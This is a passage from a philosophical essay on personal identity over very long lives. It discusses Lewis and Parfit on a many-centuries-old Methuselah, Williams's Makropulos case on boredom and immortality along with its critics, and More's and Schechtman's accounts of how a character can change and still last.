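Lewis replied in 1983 that Ann could not have the wish that Parfit had in mind. Before the operation, one shared stage does all the thinking for Ann and Beth, so they have all their thoughts in common, and no wish of theirs can be selfish on Ann's behalf and also selfish on Beth's. The nearest wish they can have is plural, with a weak form, "let at least one of us survive", and a strong form, "let all of us survive". After the operation the weak wish comes true and the strong one does not. Lewis thinks that the weak wish must be the important one, because Beth shares every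 thought that Ann has and obviously has what matters. He supports this with an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which technicians record a client's mind from time to time and play the latest recording into a blank brain if the client has a fatal accident. Leaving aside worries about the new body, anyone satisfied with this scheme mainly wants at least one of the persons involved to go on.

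This defends the theory's consistency well, but it defends common sense less well. Most people who hope to survive are not hoping that someone who shares their present thoughts will survive, and Lewis himself describes the plural wishes as imperfectly commonsensical. In the case of division, he could say that the circumstances were peculiar, but Methuselah's circumstances are ordinary for anyone who lives longer than the cut-off.

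Parfit also complained that Lewis decides how many persons are present by looking at what happens later. He compared this with claiming that East and West Germany were already two nations before 1945. The effect is stronger in a long life. If the woman dies at 137, she has been one person throughout, but if she lives one more day, infinitely many persons have shared her life from her second day onward. Lewis can answer that whether one road or two pass through a town may likewise depend on whether they separate fifty miles on. He can add that anyone counting by identity-at-a-time will find one woman on every day in either case. The answer is fair, but it means that the extra persons in his theory make no difference to how anyone counts at the time.

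### Is direct connection necessary?

The larger dispute is whether a person needs any direct psychological connections to her past. Campbell (2001), in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, contrasts Lewis with the standard psychological theory, on which a future person can be you, and have what matters in your survival, without any direct connection to you now. Lewis holds that both require connectedness. He accepts the consequence that a human body that outlasts its connections would constitute a different person later than it did at first, and many persons at once in between.

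Lewis compared persons with trains, and wrote in 1983 that a train is a maximal set of carriages, each coupled to the next. The first carriage of a very long train is not directly coupled to the last, but both belong to one train because a chain of couplings connects them. If a person were unified in this way, they would remain one person for as long as the chain lasted, as on the standard theory. Methuselah counts as many persons only because Lewis requires each stage to be directly related to all the others, as if a train needed a coupling between every pair of its carriages.

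Lewis wanted identity to coincide with what matters, which he thought includes memory, character and ambition, all of which Methuselah loses. He considered the remark "in later life I will be a different person" an extravagance among short-lived creatures but plain fact for Methuselah. Parfit replied that the remark is no extravagance even among us, because people ordinarily mean it only figuratively. He thought that a person ceases to exist only if continuity breaks, and that a slow loss of connectedness is not enough.

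On this point Parfit seems to have the better case. Nothing in Methuselah's life looks like anyone's end, and Lewis needs the many persons only to protect the principle that identity is what matters. Even then, he can protect it only by making the wish to survive a plural one. But Parfit has to say that the woman of 40 could know for certain that she will be alive at 1,040 and still lack most of what she hoped for in wanting to live that long. Many people find it hard to see what more they could ask than to be there. The standard theorist can give a third response, that continuity alone matters. The woman would then have both identity and what matters at 1,040, and the loss of her character would be a misfortune within her life, like the loss of a leg.

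### Where to draw the line

The figure of 137 years is arbitrary, and Lewis offered it only as a simplification. Setting a minimum level of connection instead is also arbitrary. If the woman's connections fade at 2 per cent a year, a person lasts 34 years when we require half of them to remain, 114 years when we require a tenth, and 228 years when we require a hundredth. To get 137 years, we would have to require about 6 per cent, and nothing about her makes that a better choice than 5 or 7.

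Parfit argues against such lines by imagining a range of operations. In the first, surgeons change nothing. In each later operation they replace a few more of his cells with dissimilar ones, so that the person who wakes has a few more of Greta Garbo's features. In the last, they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. He clearly survives the first operation and not the last, but it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could make the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Will it be me?" is empty, as it can be empty to ask whether people who restart a lapsed club have revived the old one or founded another just like it. We could choose a line, but because the choice would be arbitrary, it "cannot justify any claim about what matters".

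This is a serious objection to anyone who says that a person ends at 177 and that something terrible happens then, but Lewis does not say so. Relation R comes in degrees, and he allows the I-relation to come in degrees with it, so whatever level of connection we choose for one we must choose for the other. A person's length is then as vague as the height at which a hill becomes a mountain, and the difference between 176 and 178 is trivial on his view as well. Lewis can answer the charge of arbitrariness better than the charge that his theory gives the wrong person what matters. But the vaguer the line, the less we learn from being told that the woman of 1,040 is a different person, since all the information is in the degrees of connection, which Parfit reports directly.

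### Persons as stages

In *All the World's a Stage*, Theodore Sider proposed a way to keep Lewis's stages without holding that several persons are present where we see one. On Lewis's worm view, a person stretches through time and is made up of stages. Sider argued that the person is the stage. A woman sitting in a chair now is a momentary stage. She was once a child because an earlier stage, related to her in the right way, was a child, and she will be old if a later stage, related to her in that way, is old. Only one stage is in the chair at any time, so there is only one person there, and we don't need a special way of counting persons.

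The view also gives a simple account of division. Before the operation there is one person, and she will be both the patient on the left and the patient on the right, because both are suitably related to her. No second person shares her thoughts, so the question of whether the wrong person survived does not arise. Sider could therefore keep a version of both ideas that Lewis had tried to combine, namely that what matters to the woman is that she will exist, and that she will exist if a later stage stands in the right relation to her.

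Stage theory has trouble with counting people over time. If every stage is a person, then an enormous number of people have owned the woman's viola in the past century, even if she has owned it throughout. Sider conceded that in such counts "person" refers to a whole series of stages, so he needs worms for some purposes. Some philosophers also object that a momentary thing cannot do what persons do, such as write a history of a town. Stage theorists reply that the stage at the desk has been writing it for years, in the sense that earlier stages suitably related to her were at work on it.

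Stage theory determines how many persons are in the chair but does not specify which relation makes it true that the woman of 40 will be alive at 1,040. If the relation is continuity, she will be. If it is a direct connection of any strength, the answer depends on how her connections fade. If they all fade at 2 per cent a year, she almost certainly will not be alive then, but if one in ten fades at only 0.1 per cent, she will be. A stage theorist can let the relation vary with the purpose of the question. A pension fund that wants to know whether its client will still be drawing an income in a thousand years would use continuity. The young socialist who asks his wife not to listen to the man he may become uses loyalty to an ideal.

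## Williams: a fixed character cannot fill an endless life

The British philosopher Bernard Williams considered someone who, unlike Lewis's Methuselah, keeps her character over a very long life. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he argued that such a person would eventually run out of reasons to live. If she changed enough to avoid this, he thought, she would not get what she had hoped for in wanting to live for ever.

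### Elina Makropulos

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos is a celebrated singer, born in 1585, whom an elixir has kept at a biological age of 42 for three hundred years. Williams gives her age as 342. Other writers give it as 337, and Belshaw (2015), in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination*, suggests that the difference comes from the dates of the first productions, 1922 for the play and 1926 for the opera. She has grown cold and indifferent, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

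Williams's explanation is that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. For a life to freeze up in this way, he wrote, "it is enough, almost, that she has a human character at all", so he did not attribute it to any oddity of hers.

Williams described Elina's boredom as a reaction "almost perceptual in character". In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman distinguishes it from ordinary boredom by whether the bored person is right. A woman bored on a dull Sunday may feel that nothing could hold her interest, but she is mistaken and the feeling passes, whereas Elina feels the same and is correct. Gorman calls Elina's state insurmountable boredom, and on Williams's account any constant character will reach it if it lasts long enough.

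### Categorical desires

We have many desires only on the assumption that we will be alive. Belshaw, for example, wants a steak tomorrow if he is alive to eat it, but that desire would not give him a reason to endure great pain to escape from terrorists, whereas a wish to see *Hamlet* tomorrow might. Williams called a desire categorical if it does not depend on assuming that one will be alive, and so can give a reason to go on living. To show that people have such desires, he imagined a man considering suicide. If the man decides to live, some desire has settled the question, and it cannot be one that applied only if he went on living.

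The 40-year-old woman who is halfway through a history of her town probably has several categorical desires. Williams thought that most people live for several projects, and that life loses its point only when all or most of them have gone. He also doubted that a bare wish to stay alive could keep anyone going, since someone who has to ask whether to carry on needs to want something else.

These desires are most of what Williams meant by character. According to *Immortal Curiosity* (Tanyi and Karlander, 2013), he understood a person's character as the projects and attitudes she takes most seriously as what her life is about. This is narrower than the everyday idea, which also includes temper and habit. The woman might go on quarrelling with officials long after the quarrels had stopped giving her a reason to go on living.

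### Two conditions on a life worth wanting

Williams set two conditions that an endless life would have to meet before anyone had reason to hope for it. The first was that "it should clearly be me who lives forever", and he thought the same body continuing to exist was enough to meet it. The second was that the state in which I survive should be "adequately related" to the aims I now have in wanting to survive. He admitted that this formula was vague, but argued that my present categorical desires drive me towards the future, so I can look forward to a future only if it offers some hope for them.

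Some readers have taken both conditions to be about personal identity, as if a person would cease to exist once her categorical desires changed. Matheson, in *Practical Identity*, points out that this would expose Williams to Reid's objection to the memory criterion, since sharing desires, like remembering, is not transitive. Matheson therefore reads Williams as concerned with what he calls practical identity, roughly a person's character at a given time. His example is Stan, whose ambitions all depend on his love of pasta and his plan to learn to make it in Italy. After a car accident, Stan no longer likes pasta or wants to go. He is still Stan, but his practical identity has changed.

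Tanyi and Karlander agree that the second condition is only about character, since Williams treated identity as a physical matter. On this reading, the 1,040-year-old woman could fully meet the first condition and still fail the second.

### The dilemma

We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. A person has reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires left to pursue.
2. Her character limits the experiences and projects that can matter to her.
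3. In an endless life she either keeps her character or comes to have a different one.
4. If she keeps it, she will in time use up everything that suits it, and will have no categorical desires left.
5. If she comes to have a different one, her later life will not be adequately related to her present aims, so she has no reason now to want it.
6. So nobody has good reason to want an endless life.

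Suppose that forty projects suit the woman's character, and that each takes her 25 years. If she starts at 40, she finishes the last at 1,040 and is then in Elina's position. As Greene notes, this problem would arise in any life long enough to finish the list, not only an endless one. She could escape by becoming someone suited to other projects, but Williams would say that this gives the woman of 40 nothing to hope for.

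The argument depends heavily on step 2. Williams defended it by arguing that having a certain range of experiences, wanting to do certain sorts of thing, and having a character are connected "both as cause and as consequence". A person's character leads her to seek out some experiences and ignore others, and the experiences she has then shape her character. Someone who could be absorbed by anything at all would have no particular character.

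This is plausible, but step 4 requires the number of suitable projects to be finite, and a limited set can still be infinite. Gorman points out that removing a finite number of pursuits from an infinite list leaves an infinite list. A woman who will never care for golf, Latin or opera may still have endless music to play on the viola.

Elina's story does little to fill the gap. Belshaw, like Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, thinks we can learn little about everyone else from her few centuries. He suspects Williams of generalising from himself, because Williams was about Elina's apparent age when he wrote. Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine tiring of life, wondered whether Williams was "more easily bored than I". Gorman repeats a report that the philosopher Frances Kamm never tires of art museums, and that Parfit never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*. These reports are weak evidence too, since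 they come from people who had lived less than a century. Belshaw warns that someone who cannot imagine tiring of ice cream probably cannot imagine living for a million years either.

### Pleasures worth repeating

John Martin Fischer denies step 4, the claim that a constant character must use up what suits it. In a 1994 article he distinguished two kinds of pleasure. Some are self-exhausting. For example, a woman who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. Others, such as good food, music and sex, are repeatable, because the desire for them returns after an interval. The blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his view as being that repeatable pleasures must be suitably spaced, because mechanical repetition would spoil them. If they are, Fischer sees no reason why they could not go on for ever. Thirty years later he still held that an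 endless life could be good, as the title of his article *Why Immortality Could Be Good* (2024) indicates.

If he is right, the woman's list of projects can be finite without ever running out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add that people have desires about other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a warm biscuit. New people keep arriving, so a woman whose character never changed could keep acquiring new desires of this kind.

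Gorman replies that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, and pleasure does not always bring interest. Even a dedicated mathematician has had enough after six or seven hours, though nothing about mathematics has changed. A person who has seen her favourite film a hundred times may think as highly of it as ever but have no way left to engage with it. On Gorman's account, repeatable pleasures could sustain an endless life only if each repetition brought something new to attend to.

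Fischer's reply also protects some parts of a character better than others. The woman could love the viola at any age, but she can finish the history of her town only once, and after that it is like the mountain. On this basis she could keep mainly her tastes for ever, while Williams had in mind the projects that give a life its direction. Belshaw makes a related complaint about the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who wrote that he still loved water after drinking it for 63 years. Belshaw doubts that such a love does much to make a life meaningful.

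### Curiosity

Tanyi and Karlander accept that Williams was entitled to ask for a constant character. They think his mistake was to overlook curiosity, which they regard as a basic feature of human existence. Their reply also denies step 4, but does not depend on repetition. Curiosity is a single lasting trait, and whatever satisfies it today will not satisfy it tomorrow. A curious person could therefore keep the same character while her interests kept changing.

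Gorman describes two other desires with this structure. A painter may want to paint her best picture yet, and when she succeeds she can want the same thing again. Someone else may want to do one good deed a day, and new occasions to do so keep arising. Greene similarly imagines people with endless lives who devote themselves to helping those with short ones.

An endless list of tasks is not enough by itself. Another philosopher, Jeremy Wisnewski, had imagined an immortal who wants to master every instrument and can always invent another. Gorman doubts that anyone who had mastered the trumpet would care about mastering one with a slightly longer bell.

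Williams could ask what the woman is curious about. If she is curious about her town and indifferent to beetles, her character still limits her, and she may eventually run out of things that interest her. If she is curious about everything, her interests no longer distinguish her from any other curious person. But people can also differ in how they pursue the same interest. Two historians may study the same war, one distrusting every official account and the other looking for someone to admire. The woman could take up beetles at 600 with the same suspicion of authority she had at 40. To the extent that character lies in how a person pursues things, a constant character limits a person's experience less than Williams assumed. This does not settle whether a finite mind could keep finding new things forever.

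### Meeting old things as new

Greene challenges step 4 in another way. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a person keeps one character and that the experiences suited to it are finite. He argues that repetition will weary her only if it seems repetitive, which depends on her memory. Williams had compared a world of immortals to the Bourbons, the French royal house, "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". Greene sees no reason to expect a longer life to bring a better memory, and notes that remembering everything for ever would require an infinitely large brain. In his model, memories of the recent past are fairly accurate and slowly fade. If events vary enough that she forgets each one before it recurs, even an endless life could seem at every moment to contain no repetition.

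In the example of the forty projects, the woman finished the first when she was 65. If she remembers nothing from more than a century ago, she can take it up again at 1,040 as though for the first time, and then repeat the whole list. Six projects of 25 years each would be enough, because she would return to each after a gap of 125 years.

Belshaw proposes a similar model, which he calls a moving envelope. A person remembers about fifty years back and can imagine about fifty years ahead, with less and less detail towards the edges, and the envelope moves forward in time with her. She knows that she has seen *Hamlet* hundreds of times but can recall only a few. He stresses that she has no false beliefs about this.

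Gorman raises two doubts about whether forgetting would help. Memory is selective, and people may be least likely to forget what made a project interesting. An astute immortal would also work out that she had probably done all this before, and some people would then find repeating it futile. Belshaw answers that we already know other people have done what we do countless times, and this does not stop us. Gorman concludes that the effect depends on the person, which seems right.

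Williams's claim that experience shapes character is a harder problem for Greene. Experiences leave habits and weariness as well as memories. Elina could forget most of her performances and still be tired of singing. Greene's model works only if the woman loses her weariness too, and returns to her town's history as eager as she was at 40. Her character would then stay constant only because nothing that happened to her could change it for long.

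Greene might reply that medicine could remove the weariness. He observes that depression often involves something like a loss of categorical desire, and that doctors treat it by altering the brain without anyone thinking the patient has become someone else. To reject this reply, Williams would have to say that becoming bored by repetition is an essential part of a person's character, which Greene thinks implausible. Thompson's *‘Intimations of immortality’* (2018) similarly argues that our disposition to boredom is "radically contingent".

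### Gradual change

Belshaw also criticizes Williams for overlooking the ordinary case, in which a person develops new interests over the years and her character changes gradually. Williams considers only a character that stays fixed and a series of lives with no psychological connection between them.

Although this looks like an objection to step 3, the claim that she either keeps her character or comes to have a different one, Belshaw has to deny step 5, that she has no present reason to want the later life. This is because a gradual change that never stops also leads to a different character eventually. His example is Max, who wants to be alive in thirty years and expects that he will then have desires about the following thirty years, and so on without end. Max has no plans for the year 3000, and he accepts that the interests he will have then may not appeal to him now. Belshaw thinks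 that Max still has a reason to take the elixir. In Parfit's terms for survival, Williams requires something like connectedness between a person's present aims and her future life, while Belshaw requires only continuity.

Williams went some way towards this view. In the later essay *Persons, Character and Morality* he said that psychological changes could put a person's future "over the horizon of his interest". He added that the person might regain an interest in that future if he could see the changes as a series leading to it from where he is now.

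Tanyi and Karlander try to defend Williams with his own theory of reasons, on which a person has reason to do only what she could reach by sound deliberation from her present motives. They take a future character to be adequately related to hers if she could reason her way to it. Changes caused by brain surgery, hypnosis or religious conversion do not count, so Saul on the road to Damascus had no reason to look forward to being Paul. Tanyi and Karlander also distinguish a single decision to live for ever from a series of decisions to live somewhat longer. Elina decided dose by dose, and so could Max. Someone who decides this way never has to want the distant future, because her motives will have changed by the time it is close.

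Tanyi and Karlander try to block this escape by appealing to what Williams called practical necessity. A person sometimes finds that she cannot act otherwise, for instance that she cannot betray her brother, and so learns something about her character. She cannot throw off such limits at will, so they conclude that her character cannot change without end. They concede that something like a conversion might remove the limits, but say the result would be one of Williams's disconnected lives.

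The argument may show that part of a character is rigid, but it does not support step 4, because being unable to betray her brother does not leave a woman short of things to do. Practical necessity fits well with Thompson's second reply to Williams, that we might keep some of our most important desires and projects for ever while passing through an array of others. This is an alternative to both possibilities in step 3, because the woman would always keep some of her original character and would also have new things to pursue. She might keep her devotion to her family and the viola, and devote herself to a town, a science or a cause for a century at a time. Thompson does need the lasting projects to be inexhaustible, or at least repeatable. Otherwise the woman would lose them one by one and end up in Max's position.

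Matheson describes a case that seems to favour Williams. An elixir will let you live on, but over a few years it will slowly change your character into the kind you most despise. Matheson would refuse it, and suspects that most people would too. He concludes that we care more about keeping our practical identity than about continuing to exist. But the elixir makes your character both different and, by your current standards, bad, and someone might refuse it only because the new character is bad. A fairer test would be an elixir that gave you, over several centuries, a character that you now neither share nor dislike. It is much less clear that most people would refuse that. Matheson also allows that the person who eventually lived such a life might find it meaningful.

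### Gorman's defence

Gorman defends Williams against the complaint that he ignores evolving desires. The philosopher Aaron Smuts read Williams as requiring a person to pursue the same categorical desires for ever, and replied that people acquire new ones all the time. Gorman thinks Williams never required this. On Gorman's reading, the two conditions limit which new desires a person can acquire. She can want things at 500 that she did not want at 40, but only if those desires can develop from her earlier life and she can recognise them as her own.

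This gives a new argument for step 4 that also covers people who change. There may be infinitely many pursuits in the world, but at any time only a few of them can interest a particular person, given her history. She cannot change this by deciding to take an interest in something. If the woman took up golf at 900 purely to ward off boredom, she would care about it only as a means, as a traveller cares about finding her seat on an aeroplane only because she wants to reach London. Williams called this detachment from one's own projects alienation. On Gorman's reading, he believed it a fact of human psychology that everyone would eventually run out of pursuits that did not alienate them.

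Whether she runs out of projects then depends on how many new ones each project leads to. Suppose that the woman starts with ten projects, and that each one she finishes leads to 0.9 new ones on average. She can expect to complete a hundred in all, which would last her a thousand years at ten years each. If each led to 1.1 on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution, she would have about an 86 per cent chance of never running out. Neither Williams nor Gorman offers evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. Even at the higher figure, her projects after several thousand years might have nothing in common with those she began with, so step 5 would still be a problem for her.

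Gorman does not accept Williams's full conclusion, because of the examples of the painter and the person who does good deeds. A person could enjoy an endless life if she had at least one inexhaustible desire, or if she could return to old projects without finding them futile. But nobody can find out that she is such a person without living far longer than anyone has. In Gorman's table of the choice, taking the elixir has a value of plus infinity for someone with the right psychology and minus infinity for anyone else, while refusing it has a value of 100 for both. If a person has some chance of either outcome, the expected value of taking the elixir is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Gorman advises great caution.

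The table assumes that the drinker cannot change her mind. Belshaw points out that if the elixir comes with an antidote, even the worst boredom is a manageable risk, and Elina did have a way out. But he adds that giving up on living for ever may be very hard, since one can always suspect that things will improve.

### Dying too late

In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) defends Williams. He does not dispute most critics' objection that we cannot be certain of running out of things to live for, but he thinks Williams needed only two weaker claims. The first is that we could conceivably run out. The second, which he says most readers have ignored, is that if we do, we will have died too late.

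Hauskeller's reading makes sense of Williams's remark that nothing would do for eternity except something that made boredom "unthinkable", which many critics found excessive. But it also turns Williams's argument into a warning about long lives, which someone could accept while believing that many characters would last for ever. The warning applies to lives of ordinary length too, since a person of 85 may already have lost everything that she lived for.

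A small risk adds up over a longer life. Over endless time, the woman would be virtually certain to run out of categorical desires, just as she would be virtually certain to have a fatal accident, unless the risk kept falling. But Belshaw observes that the same reasoning applies to recovery. Moods change, and if everything possible happens sooner or later, a long boredom will end too. If Elina had taken another dose, she might eventually have wanted to sing again.

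## The view that a character can last by changing in the right way

Belshaw's Max takes the elixir although he expects to develop interests that do not appeal to him now. On Williams's account, that future has too little to do with Max's present aims. Other writers hold that a character can survive the loss of any particular trait if later traits grow out of earlier ones through the person's own reasons and choices.

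Suppose a woman who quarrels with officials at 40 has become an official by the age of 600. If she took the post because a head injury gave her a liking for administrative work, her old character had little to do with the change. But if she took it because a century of quarrelling had convinced her that someone decent had to do the job, her old character produced the new one.

### Values and projects

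Max More, a philosopher and prominent transhumanist (someone who hopes to overcome human limits through technology), developed one version of this view in his dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*. "Diachronic" means extended through time. In *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014), he uses "self" for the person who lasts through the whole life. He avoids Parfit's talk of successive selves because it suggests sharp borders where there are none. For example, we can put the line between the adolescent self and the adult self at 13, 16, 18 or 21.

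More accepts that continuity is enough for a person to survive, but thinks Parfit said too little about which connections matter most. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), he ranks memories of facts and events lowest, ordinary beliefs just above them, and values and projects highest. If a timid man with no interest in politics woke up with Winston Churchill's memories, he would not be Churchill. But if a woman lost all her memories of particular events and kept her values, projects and temperament, her friends would easily recognise her.

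Within each kind, More weighs a trait by how many other traits depend on it, how many areas of life it affects, how hard it is to change and whether it overrides other traits when they conflict. He also counts how much the person would feel changed by losing it. By these standards, the woman's loyalty to her brother far outweighs the way she laces her boots.

More borrows his account of values from the philosopher Stephen White. If a pill let you add, remove, strengthen or weaken any of your basic desires, you would have to decide which to keep by consulting your other desires, since you would have nothing else to go on. An alcoholic's strongest desire may be for drink, but she would remove it because it conflicts with her wishes for health, work and friendship. Your values are, roughly, the desires that would survive this process because many others support them, together with your firmest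 commitments. Projects are long-term plans for acting on those values.

On this account, a person's behaviour can change enormously while her character changes little. In More's example, a computer analyst at the CIA resigns to lobby Congress about schools. His days are completely different, but he has always feared that his ideal of American society would be corrupted, and he has decided that he can protect it better through education. The woman's move into office could be a change of this kind.

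More also distinguishes losing traits from gaining them. Suppose someone keeps half of her present traits. If she gains nothing, her later mind is a diminished version of the earlier one. If she gains as many traits as she loses, half of her later traits are old. If her mind grows to fifty times its original size, the traits she kept make up only 1 per cent of the total. More thinks that someone who lived for many centuries might be in the third position, and that most people would prefer it to the other two.

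### Becoming someone and being replaced

More's other test concerns the pace of change. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), he imagines a person who loses 40 per cent of her characteristics every day and gains new ones in their place. After four days she has about an eighth of the originals. She passes Parfit's test because she keeps more than half each day, but More doubts that anyone could survive this intact. He proposes that a person lasts as long as she can assimilate the changes. She assimilates a new belief by working out what it implies and which of her other beliefs it contradicts, and a new desire by fitting it in with the desires she already has.

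This view distinguishes becoming someone different from being replaced by someone different, though More admits that there is no sharp line between them. It also gives a reason for the common feeling that a change of mind over four centuries differs from the same change overnight, since the slower change allows time for assimilation. But time is not enough, because dementia can break up a personality gradually and leave the person with nothing to assimilate.

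More tests his view against an example from the philosopher Raymond Martin, who imagines a painless operation that would give you all the physical and psychological traits you most want. The more you changed, the more of your memories you would lose. Martin thinks most people would accept even if the operation ended their identity, and concludes that many of us want fulfilment more than continued existence. More agrees that many would accept, but denies that most of them would become someone else. He ranks memories low in importance to identity, and new abilities need not replace existing traits. Most importantly, people choose an ideal self by their present values, so an honest woman would not picture her ideal self as a liar.

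This is a good answer for a single operation, but over a thousand years the ideal can change too. More expects his own values to develop as he comes to understand the world and himself better. The woman's ideal at 40 would guide her first changes, but her ideal at 140 would guide the next ones, and nothing in More's answer to Martin guarantees that her later ideals will resemble the first.

### A life as a story

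The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that people create their identities by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. They don't need to write these stories down, but they must be able to explain parts of them when asked, and the stories must broadly fit the facts. A man who thinks he is Napoleon has a story, but it doesn't fit the facts.

A later trait belongs to the same story if the earlier part of the life helps to make sense of it. Coming later is not enough. If a violist stops playing because an infection damages her hearing, the infection explains the change, but her character does not. If she then turns to teaching because she cannot bear to leave music altogether, her new patience with beginners grows out of her old love of the viola.

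The bioethicist Walter Glannon has argued that greatly extending life could not be desirable for beings like us. According to the commentary *What sort of person could have a radically extended lifespan?*, he thinks the person living the later part of such a life would be too unlike the one who chose it to be the same person. In *Life-extending enhancements and the narrative approach to personal identity*, Sauchelli (2017) points out that this relies on a psychological theory of identity, and argues that two versions of the narrative approach give good reasons to reject Glannon's conclusion. On the self-constituting version, a person makes her identity through her own account of her life, while on the relational version other people help to make it.

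The narrative approach suits this dispute because people in stories change. A reader who compared only the first and last chapters of a long novel might not recognise the heroine, but she would still be the same person. However, chain continuity also defeats Glannon's argument, and Beck (2013), in *The Misunderstandings of the Self-Understanding View*, doubts that Schechtman has found a fault in the mainstream psychological view that needs fixing. If he is right, we do not need stories to explain how the woman survives to 1,040, though they may still help to explain which of her later traits are really hers.

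Identity can't require a finished story, because then nobody alive would have one. This counts against the view that an endless life would have no settled meaning because the meaning of any episode depends on how everything turns out. Schechtman's book *Staying Alive* (2014) likens identity to a piece of music, a structure that unfolds in time, as her interviewer mentions in *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*. Music is a better comparison than a finished story, since listeners can hear that a passage develops an earlier theme long before the piece is over. In a talk, *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, More similarly argues that meaning comes from continuing development rather than from a fixed endpoint.

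Forgetting is a bigger problem for the narrative view than the lack of an end. The philosopher Nicholas Agar's worry about radical enhancement is based on autobiographical memory, which an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares to the tale we tell ourselves about who we are. The brain stores the salient points of the past and reconstructs the rest. At 1,040 the woman would have very few of these points left from her first century, and she might construct a convincing but false story about the girl she had been. On the relational version, people who knew her could correct the story, but only if they had lived as long as she had and remembered better.

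Some people say they do not experience their lives as stories. The philosopher Galen Strawson, who counts himself among them, calls them Episodics. Mackenzie (2010) and a co-author question whether his conception is coherent, drawing on Elyn Saks's autobiographical account of living with schizophrenia. They also criticise Schechtman because they think her account obscures the difference between making oneself through a story and being autonomous. A woman could fit a trait into her story and still wish she were rid of it. So a good story is not enough to show that a change was her own.

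### Schild's ladder

The science fiction writer Greg Egan uses geometry to give a precise picture of this view in his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002). The main character remembers being nine, when he could expect to outlive the stars and was afraid that he would turn into someone else. His father responded by asking him to carry an arrow across the surface of a globe while keeping it pointing the same way.

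On flat paper this is easy, but on a globe "the same way" has no obvious meaning at two distant places, so the boy works in short steps. The arrow's tail is at one point of his path, and he wants a matching arrow at the next point. He draws the shortest line from the arrow's tip to the next point and marks its middle. Then he draws a line from the arrow's tail through the mark and the same distance beyond it. The new arrow runs from the next point to the end of this line. On flat paper the two lines would be the diagonals of a parallelogram, so the arrows would be exactly parallel. On a globe they are very nearly parallel, and the error shrinks as the steps get shorter. The construction is called Schild's ladder, after the physicist Alfred Schild, and it approximates a process called parallel transport.

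The father then draws a second path between the same two points. The boy repeats the construction and gets a different arrow. He thinks he has made a mistake, but his father tells him that there is always a way to carry the arrow forward and that "it depends on the path you take".

Baez's *General Relativity Tutorial* describes a walk that shows why. You start at the North Pole with a javelin pointing down the Greenwich meridian and walk south along that line, so the javelin points straight ahead of you all the way to the equator. You then walk a quarter of the way round the equator to the east without turning the javelin, which keeps pointing south, to your right. Finally, you walk north to the pole with the javelin still pointing south, behind you. When you arrive, it points down the meridian you have just climbed, 90 degrees from Greenwich. *Holonomy, Parallel Transport and Foucault's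 Pendulum* stresses that the javelin has turned although you were careful never to twist it.

The angle, in radians, is the area inside the loop divided by the square of the globe's radius. This loop encloses an eighth of the globe's surface, which gives π/2, or 90 degrees. A loop on the Earth that enclosed a million square kilometres would turn the arrow by only about 1.4 degrees.

The father's moral is that the boy will never stop changing but need not drift. Each day he can consider who he has been and what he has newly seen, and decide honestly who to become. He should not expect other people to share his sense of direction unless they started where he did and took every step with him.

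The arrow stands for a character, the path stands for a course of experience, and the surface is curved because the order of experiences matters. If the woman's brother dies before she takes office, she may become an official who is gentle with the bereaved. If he dies after she has had forty years of routine, she may treat his death as routine too. If a machine made a perfect duplicate of her at 40, and the two women lived through different centuries with equal honesty, they could end up with opposed characters without either having betrayed the woman they both remember being.

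The globe also illustrates the difference between faithful change and drift. If the boy's hand shook and turned the arrow a little at random, his errors would leave it pointing in a new direction. But the arrow can end up pointing just as far from its original direction when his hand is steady, so we cannot tell from the size of a change in someone's character whether she was faithful to it. People sometimes change without any reason of their own, as when they pick up the accent or opinions of those around them. On More's account, such a trait becomes theirs only once they have fitted it in with the rest of their character.

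### Endorsed steps to a character she would reject

Suppose that at 40 the woman quarrels with officials because they decide people's lives without listening to them. At 90 she takes office to stop this. By 160 she has seen that hearing every complaint in full delays help for those who need it most, so she limits the hearings. At 240 she finds that trained assessors make fewer mistakes than the hearings do, and she lets them decide most cases. At 400 she abolishes appeals. She has good reasons for each step, approves of it beforehand and does not regret it later, yet at 40 she would have loathed the official she has become by 400.

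Endorsement has the same weakness as memory in Reid's story of the officer. The woman of 160 can approve of the woman of 240, and the woman of 240 can approve of the woman of 400, but the woman of 160 would be appalled by the abolition of appeals.

One reply is that the disapproval of the woman of 40 does not settle the matter. Most ten-year-olds would reject the adults they become, and we do not conclude that the adults have betrayed them. The woman of 40 may have been wrong about hearings. This reply is often right, but not in every case. Parfit's young Russian expects that he will later have what he considers good reasons for keeping his estates, and he already calls that corruption.

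More intends his principles to help here, and describes them as lines drawn across a gradual slope that has no natural place to stop. If the woman had made it a principle never to let anyone decide a case without hearing the person concerned, she would have stopped at 240. But More also thinks a rational person keeps even her commitments open to revision, such as a promise to herself never to lie to her friends.

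Egan sees the same difficulty. Another of his characters, Cass, lives in a future where people can turn themselves into almost anything, and she thinks people can keep an identity only by drawing their own boundaries. She refuses many comforts on principle. Yet she fears that after a few years in a cramped research station her principles will seem like "masochistic nonsense", and she believes that someone who stopped asking whether the boundaries were in the right place would have no real choices. Such principles slow the change in a character without determining what it becomes. A principle that the woman could never revise would constrain her character more, but then something in her would last by staying the same, as in Thompson's suggestion that we might keep a few central projects for ever.

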